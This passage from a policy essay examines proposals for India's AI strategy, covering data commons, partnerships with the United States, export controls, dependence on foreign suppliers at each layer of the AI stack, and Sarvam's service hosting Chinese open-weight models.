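This is fast growth, but there have been about four downloads per dataset or model, and about two per user. Either a few popular items account for most of the use or hardly anyone is using the platform heavily. Sachdeva reports that the ministry set no targets and that no figures show whether the data has been useful, though Sarvam and BharatGen have drawn on it for their models. Only institutions can contribute, and they can require users to ask permission before downloading. The number of datasets doesn't show whether the data is poor, as Suri feared it would be on a government platform.

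The government has moved a little towards Suri's idea of several marketplaces. In July 2026 the IT minister said the government was considering a pilot of "data trusts" at IIT Hyderabad, according to IANS's *Govt considers pilot AI data trust at IIT Hyderabad* (2026). Each trust would hold one sector's data for start-ups, researchers and companies to use under clear rules. The state of Telangana already has an exchange that lets organisations share data without pooling it, according to ICTworks.

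Money for data remains short, because the IndiaAI Mission still sets aside far less for it than for compute. In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) argues that this is backwards, because competition among chip companies makes compute cheaper every year whether or not India subsidises it, while India's real advantage is its variety of languages. This argument supports Suri's priorities better than the usual claim, which Suri repeats, that data is the new oil. Recording and labelling speech takes people's time, and India can't count on foreign companies to do it for the smaller languages.

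IANS reports that Bhashini has over 350 language models and more than 100 uses, including telephone services and job searches in local languages. Nag says people contribute more speech once they see such benefits. In 2025 Suri judged that the programme was progressing well, citing more than 100 million inferences, or individual model runs, reported in September 2024. These figures don't show how much speech Bhashini has collected in each language or how well its models understand a farmer in Goa.

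### Sharing AI resources with other countries

Suri also proposes extending the DPI approach abroad, with India building international coalitions around shared cloud computing and a global data commons. His example for the cloud is Open Cloud Compute, an Indian plan for a network where users could rent computing power from many suppliers under common rules, much as UPI users can choose any app. He gives the idea only a few lines and says it needs more research.

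The February 2026 summit in New Delhi took up the same idea. Ninety countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund support its declaration, published by the Ministry of External Affairs (2026). The declaration "takes note" of a voluntary, non-binding Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which promotes access to data, compute and models. According to Singh and colleagues, only 25 countries and international organisations endorsed the charter.

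The summit also launched a Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of case studies. One entry describes Adalat AI, a tool used in Indian courts that African countries with similar legal systems are now trying out. These case studies can help other governments avoid repeating mistakes, but unlike Suri's data commons, they don't supply data for training models.

MAITRI, a proposed platform for sharing datasets, models, compute and expertise, is much closer to what Suri had in mind. Saurabh Garg, a senior civil servant who chaired the working group behind it, says in Singh and Garg's *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?* (2026) that India's experience with DPI informed the design. In May 2026 the platform's architecture, funding and data-sharing rules were still undecided. Creative Commons, the organisation behind the open licences, thinks shared resources lack durable bodies to look after them.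 The National Payments Corporation does this job for UPI, and MAITRI will need a similar body that governments with very different laws can trust.

Governments have made firmer promises about commercial data than about the digital commons. Tech Policy Press' *What the India AI Summit Leaders Declaration Means for the Future* notes that the declaration contains no concrete commitments on the digital commons, while recent trade agreements, including one between India and the United States, oblige countries to let data flow freely. Such an agreement could make it harder for India to reserve data for its own firms, if it ever decided to.

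## Which partners does Suri want for India, and how much autonomy would they leave it?

Suri proposes many partners for India, but not China. In his 2025 paper, he calls for joint AI research with the United States, Europe, Australia, Japan and "other friendly nations", supported by university exchanges and fellowships. He wants India to form a coalition with Europe and the Middle East around open-source standards for AI. He also wants India to speak for the Global South, broadly the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America, and to help prevent a "Second Great Divergence" between countries that have AI and countries that don't. In the first Great Divergence, western European incomes rose far above Asian ones.

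Suri also expects the friendly nations to agree with India on limits to unethical uses of AI. Such agreement already looked doubtful when he published his plan, two weeks after a Paris summit that Narendra Modi co-chaired. At the summit, the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against too much regulation, and the United States refused to sign the closing declaration. Joint research requires less of the partners, and India needs it more because so few of its AI papers have foreign co-authors.

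### "AI for All" and "Competitiveness in AI"

Suri would keep India's existing policy, "AI for All", which comes from a NITI Aayog strategy. It concentrates on fields such as farming, health and education, and on offering what works to other developing countries. He would add "Competitiveness in AI", which means having researchers and companies that can compete with American and Chinese ones. He calls it a "fundamental change in approach".

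He wants India to balance the two aims but gives no rule for when they conflict. Suppose a state government wants a telephone service that answers farmers' questions, and a Chinese open-weight model running on an Indian server would do it best and most cheaply. If the aim is to help farmers, the state should use the Chinese model. If the aim is to compete, it might pay more for a slightly worse Indian one, because an Indian firm would gain revenue and experience. A ministry would have to decide how much worse or more expensive the Indian model could be.

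India would face the same conflict abroad, because it would speak for the countries without AI while trying to join those that have it. India and the countries without AI share an interest in open models and shared data, but their interests may diverge once an Indian company wants to sell Kenya what an American company now sells India.

### Open source after DeepSeek

In March 2025, six weeks after DeepSeek released R1, the discussion in India was about securing chips and building a national language model. Suri praised the government's speed but thought other things mattered as much or more. DeepSeek encouraged him because it competed with ChatGPT at a much lower training cost, which suits a country that "champions frugal innovation". He wanted India to back open-source AI.

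A start-up's choice of model illustrates his reasoning. With a closed model, the start-up sends every request to the owner's servers and pays for each one. The owner can raise the price, retire the model, launch a rival product or obey a government order to stop serving Indians. With an open-weight model, the start-up runs its own copy on chips it owns or rents and adjusts the model with its own data. Indian firms are used to working with open technology. According to Carnegie India, a Competition Commission of India survey found that 76% of start-ups build their applications on it.

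Open-weight models give a start-up less than fully open-source software would. Developers often publish the parameters but withhold the training data and some of their methods, so an Indian firm can use and alter the model but cannot rebuild it. Because anyone can download the model, it also gives an Indian firm no edge over a Vietnamese or American one.

This fits awkwardly with *The Great Tech Game*, in which Suri wanted Indians to earn money from unique technology they own. The two positions are compatible if Indian firms treat the model as a common base and profit from what they add to it, such as local data, customers and good service. India's payment apps do much the same with UPI.

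### What the United States has offered and withdrawn

India and the United States launched the Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET) in January 2023 under their national security advisers. It covered AI, chips, quantum computing, space and defence. The two best-known agreements of that period did little for Indian AI. One was an American plan to make fighter-jet engines with an Indian state company, and the other was for a plant in Gujarat where Micron, an American chipmaker, would assemble and test memory chips.

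In February 2025 Modi and Donald Trump announced a successor called TRUST, which Suri described as a re-branding. They promised a plan by the end of the year for large-scale AI infrastructure "of US origin" in India. This infrastructure would give Indian firms more computing power without making them owners of the technology. Relations then worsened, and by August the United States had imposed 50% tariffs on many Indian goods.

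The AI Diffusion Framework, a rule that the departing Biden administration published in January 2025, was the most direct threat to India's chip supply. It sorted countries into tiers and placed India in the middle one, below close allies such as Japan and Britain. The basic limit for a middle-tier country was about 50,000 advanced GPUs, but there were ways to get more. Takshashila Institution's *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* lists four routes by which India could have bought chips, including approved status for trusted buyers and one-off licences.

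American cloud companies with a global authorisation could also have placed up to 7% of their chips in India. A Business Standard columnist estimated that this would let each of the largest firms place more than 7,000 chips a year there. India could therefore have hosted more chips than the limit suggested, but American companies would have owned many of the extra ones.

The rule applied to some models as well as chips. According to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, an advanced model trained on US-controlled hardware would have come under US export controls unless its developer published the weights. CSIS thought this might push middle-tier countries towards open-source AI. On this reading, an Indian company could have avoided the controls on its model by publishing the weights, which is a better reason for openness than the low cost of DeepSeek's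 training.

Suri's paper devotes one sentence to the US chip restrictions, which he thought might delay India's later purchases. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply. It cited the burden on American business and the harm to relations with countries reduced to "second-tier status", as quoted in the Takshashila Institution's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India*. The delay Suri feared did not stop the Indian government's GPU programme, which has since grown to more than 38,000 chips.

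American officials have since relied on agreements with partners and orders to particular companies. On the last day of the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, India signed Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on supply chains for chips and AI. Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, had expected India to join, but not so soon. India also signed an AI Opportunity Partnership with the United States. Raja Mohan (2026), in *India and the United States*, judged that the two agreements helped renew the two countries' technology relationship after a turbulent year.

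Four months later Indian users lost access to two American models anyway. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.

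American customers lost the models too, so this was not aimed at India. But it showed that a Pax Silica member could lose a service overnight because of a decision it had no part in.

S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, was in Washington for a Pax Silica summit while the models were unavailable. "We can't have abrupt cutoffs," he said, according to ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026). He said the US had given an assurance that access would not be a problem for "trusted partners". The assurance has some value because American companies want Indian customers, but American officials decide which countries they trust and can change their minds.

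### Who controls each layer of the stack

The harm from a cutoff depends on which layer of the stack it affects and how much of that layer is already in India.

| Layer | Who controls it in India | What a supplier could stop | What would still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia designs most of the AI chips, and factories in Taiwan make them | New deliveries, repairs and software updates | Chips already in India |
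| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, with smaller Indian providers | Accounts, storage and computing | Services on Indian-run servers |
| Models | American firms own the leading closed models; Chinese, American and Indian developers publish open ones | Closed models, and future open releases | Weights that someone in India has downloaded |
| Data | Foreign platforms, companies operating in India and government departments | Access to a platform's records | Copies held by Indian organisations |
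| Applications | Indian and foreign firms, with Google and Apple running the main app stores | App-store distribution, and any foreign service inside the app | Websites and telephone services that use local models |

India depends most heavily on foreign suppliers for chips. Of the first 18,000 or so GPUs in the government's programme, Suri's paper lists 12,896 Nvidia H100s and 1,480 H200s, so Nvidia, an American company, designed more than three-quarters of them. A halt in sales would hurt India only gradually, because the chips already there would run for years while falling behind newer ones.

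A provider can cut off a cloud service or closed model the same day it decides to. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services, including staff email, at Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner. Microsoft did this even though it is an American company and India had not imposed the sanctions. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

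These are also the layers where a fallback is easiest to arrange. A hospital can keep a copy of its records with an Indian provider and a downloaded model as a backup, but no Indian organisation can maintain a backup chip industry. Open standards also make it easier to switch suppliers. Carnegie India reports that India's National Statistics Office has connected its data portal to AI systems through the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic devised the protocol, but because it is an open standard, the office could go on using it in June with any other company's models.

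### Make everything, move closer to Washington, or spread the risk?

Suri's programme assumes foreign chips, foreign research partners and foreign technology companies training Indian workers. Some Indians want the country to produce the whole stack instead. Suri shares their dislike of renting essential technology, and the events of June 2026 strengthened their case. But an Indian chip factory would not end the dependence, because making the most advanced chips requires lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes. The plant Tata is building in Gujarat is for much older kinds of chip. Krishnan said after his Washington talks that both governments recognised that no country could build the entire AI ecosystem alone.

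Closer alignment with the United States would bring India chips, investment and research links sooner than any domestic programme. Suri puts the United States first among his research partners, so he plainly accepts some alignment. The objection is that India would be a junior member. Pacific Forum, a foreign-policy institute in Honolulu, warned in July 2026 against "mistaking access for autonomy" in Pax Silica, since those at the centre of such a system usually make the decisions. It thought India's greatest risk was joining on unequal terms, rather than being left out.

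India does have some bargaining power. ThePrint's *Joining Pax Silica is not all positives for India* (2026) argues that without India the alliance would look like an elite club. This leverage may win India concessions on the wording of an agreement or a seat at a meeting, but it is less likely to matter when the Commerce Department believes a model endangers American security.

The Takshashila Institution, a policy research centre in Bengaluru, considers resilience and open technology more important than owning every layer. On this view, India should have several suppliers, rely on technology that no one can withdraw, and accept that foreigners will own much of it. Suri is closest to this position when he writes about open source and coalitions. He departs from it when he writes about leadership, because a resilient country can still be a customer, and he doesn't want India to remain one.

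Takshashila's approach is better than Suri's for protecting India against cutoffs, because a second supplier or a downloaded model costs less than leading the field and works sooner. Both are backups, like the extra telegraph lines that the British committee wanted in 1866. Suri's approach is better if the aim is for Indians to earn the profits.

### Sarvam's Chinese models

On 17 November 2026, Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan repeated his warning that India could become a digital colony at a conference in Bengaluru. Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reports that on the same day Sarvam opened Token Factory, a service that gives customers access to Sarvam's models and those of other developers. Business Standard's *Explained* (2026) names seven models, five of them from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. The other two are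 Google's Gemma and Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model.

A customer's software sends a question to Sarvam and specifies a model. Sarvam's system directs the request to GPUs in India, where the model generates an answer one token, or fragment of text, at a time. The system stores parts of earlier prompts to save work if they are needed again. The customer pays by the token. DeepSeek's staff in China never receive the question, because Sarvam runs its own copy of the model.

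Critics objected that Sarvam, a subsidised company, was selling Chinese AI. Its founders replied that private investors had paid for all the chips behind the service and that the revenue would help pay for new Indian models, according to Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026). The government also denied any misuse of its support, saying it had helped Sarvam develop Indian models and that the commercial service was separate, as Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026) reports.

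The government had little basis for objecting to the principle, since the IT minister had said in January 2025 that India would host DeepSeek's model on its own servers. According to Carnegie India, official restrictions on DeepSeek were mainly about services hosted in China and where they stored Indians' data.

Much of the disagreement is over what "sovereign" means. Raghavan defends Token Factory by saying it keeps data in India. Otherwise, he says, Indians pay for the tokens and then "double-pay" with data that improves someone else's model. Krishnan's concern in Washington was uninterrupted service. Suri wants Indians to own the technology and earn from it. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan count companies that run models for others as part of the AI industry India needs.

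Pranay Kotasthane, a researcher at Takshashila, criticised the American chip rule for breaking Tinbergen's rule, under which a government needs a separate policy instrument for each target. India has made a similar mistake with sovereign AI by expecting one national model to protect data, guarantee service, earn profits and train researchers. Token Factory protects data, makes the service hard to interrupt and earns some revenue for an Indian company, although that company has American investors. Engineers learn from it how to run large models efficiently, but not how to train them.

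Open models thus remove only some kinds of dependence. A Chinese developer can't raise the price of a model that Sarvam has already downloaded, or see what Indians ask it. But the developer can keep its next model closed, and Sarvam's copy would then become outdated. A model trained in China may also reflect Beijing's views, such as on Arunachal Pradesh, an Indian state that China claims. Engineers may not find every flaw by testing the model, and Sarvam would still need foreign chips to run it. And since Pax Silica is partly meant to keep China out of supply chains, American officials might ask India why so much of its AI is Chinese.

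The strongest protection is a model that India can keep improving by itself. Sarvam AI says in *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* that it trained its two existing models from scratch in India. It plans to build a trillion-parameter model next, for coding, cybersecurity and biology.

Customers, however, already have a reason to choose the Chinese models. Sarvam processes more than 450 billion tokens a day on one of DeepSeek's models alone. Its service uses the same request format as OpenAI's, so a customer can leave an American provider by changing an address and a model name. Moving from DeepSeek to Sarvam's own model is just as easy. If the income from serving DeepSeek's model pays for a good Indian model, Suri will have an example of open source helping an Indian company compete. But Sarvam's investors could also conclude from that income that the company doesn't need to build one.
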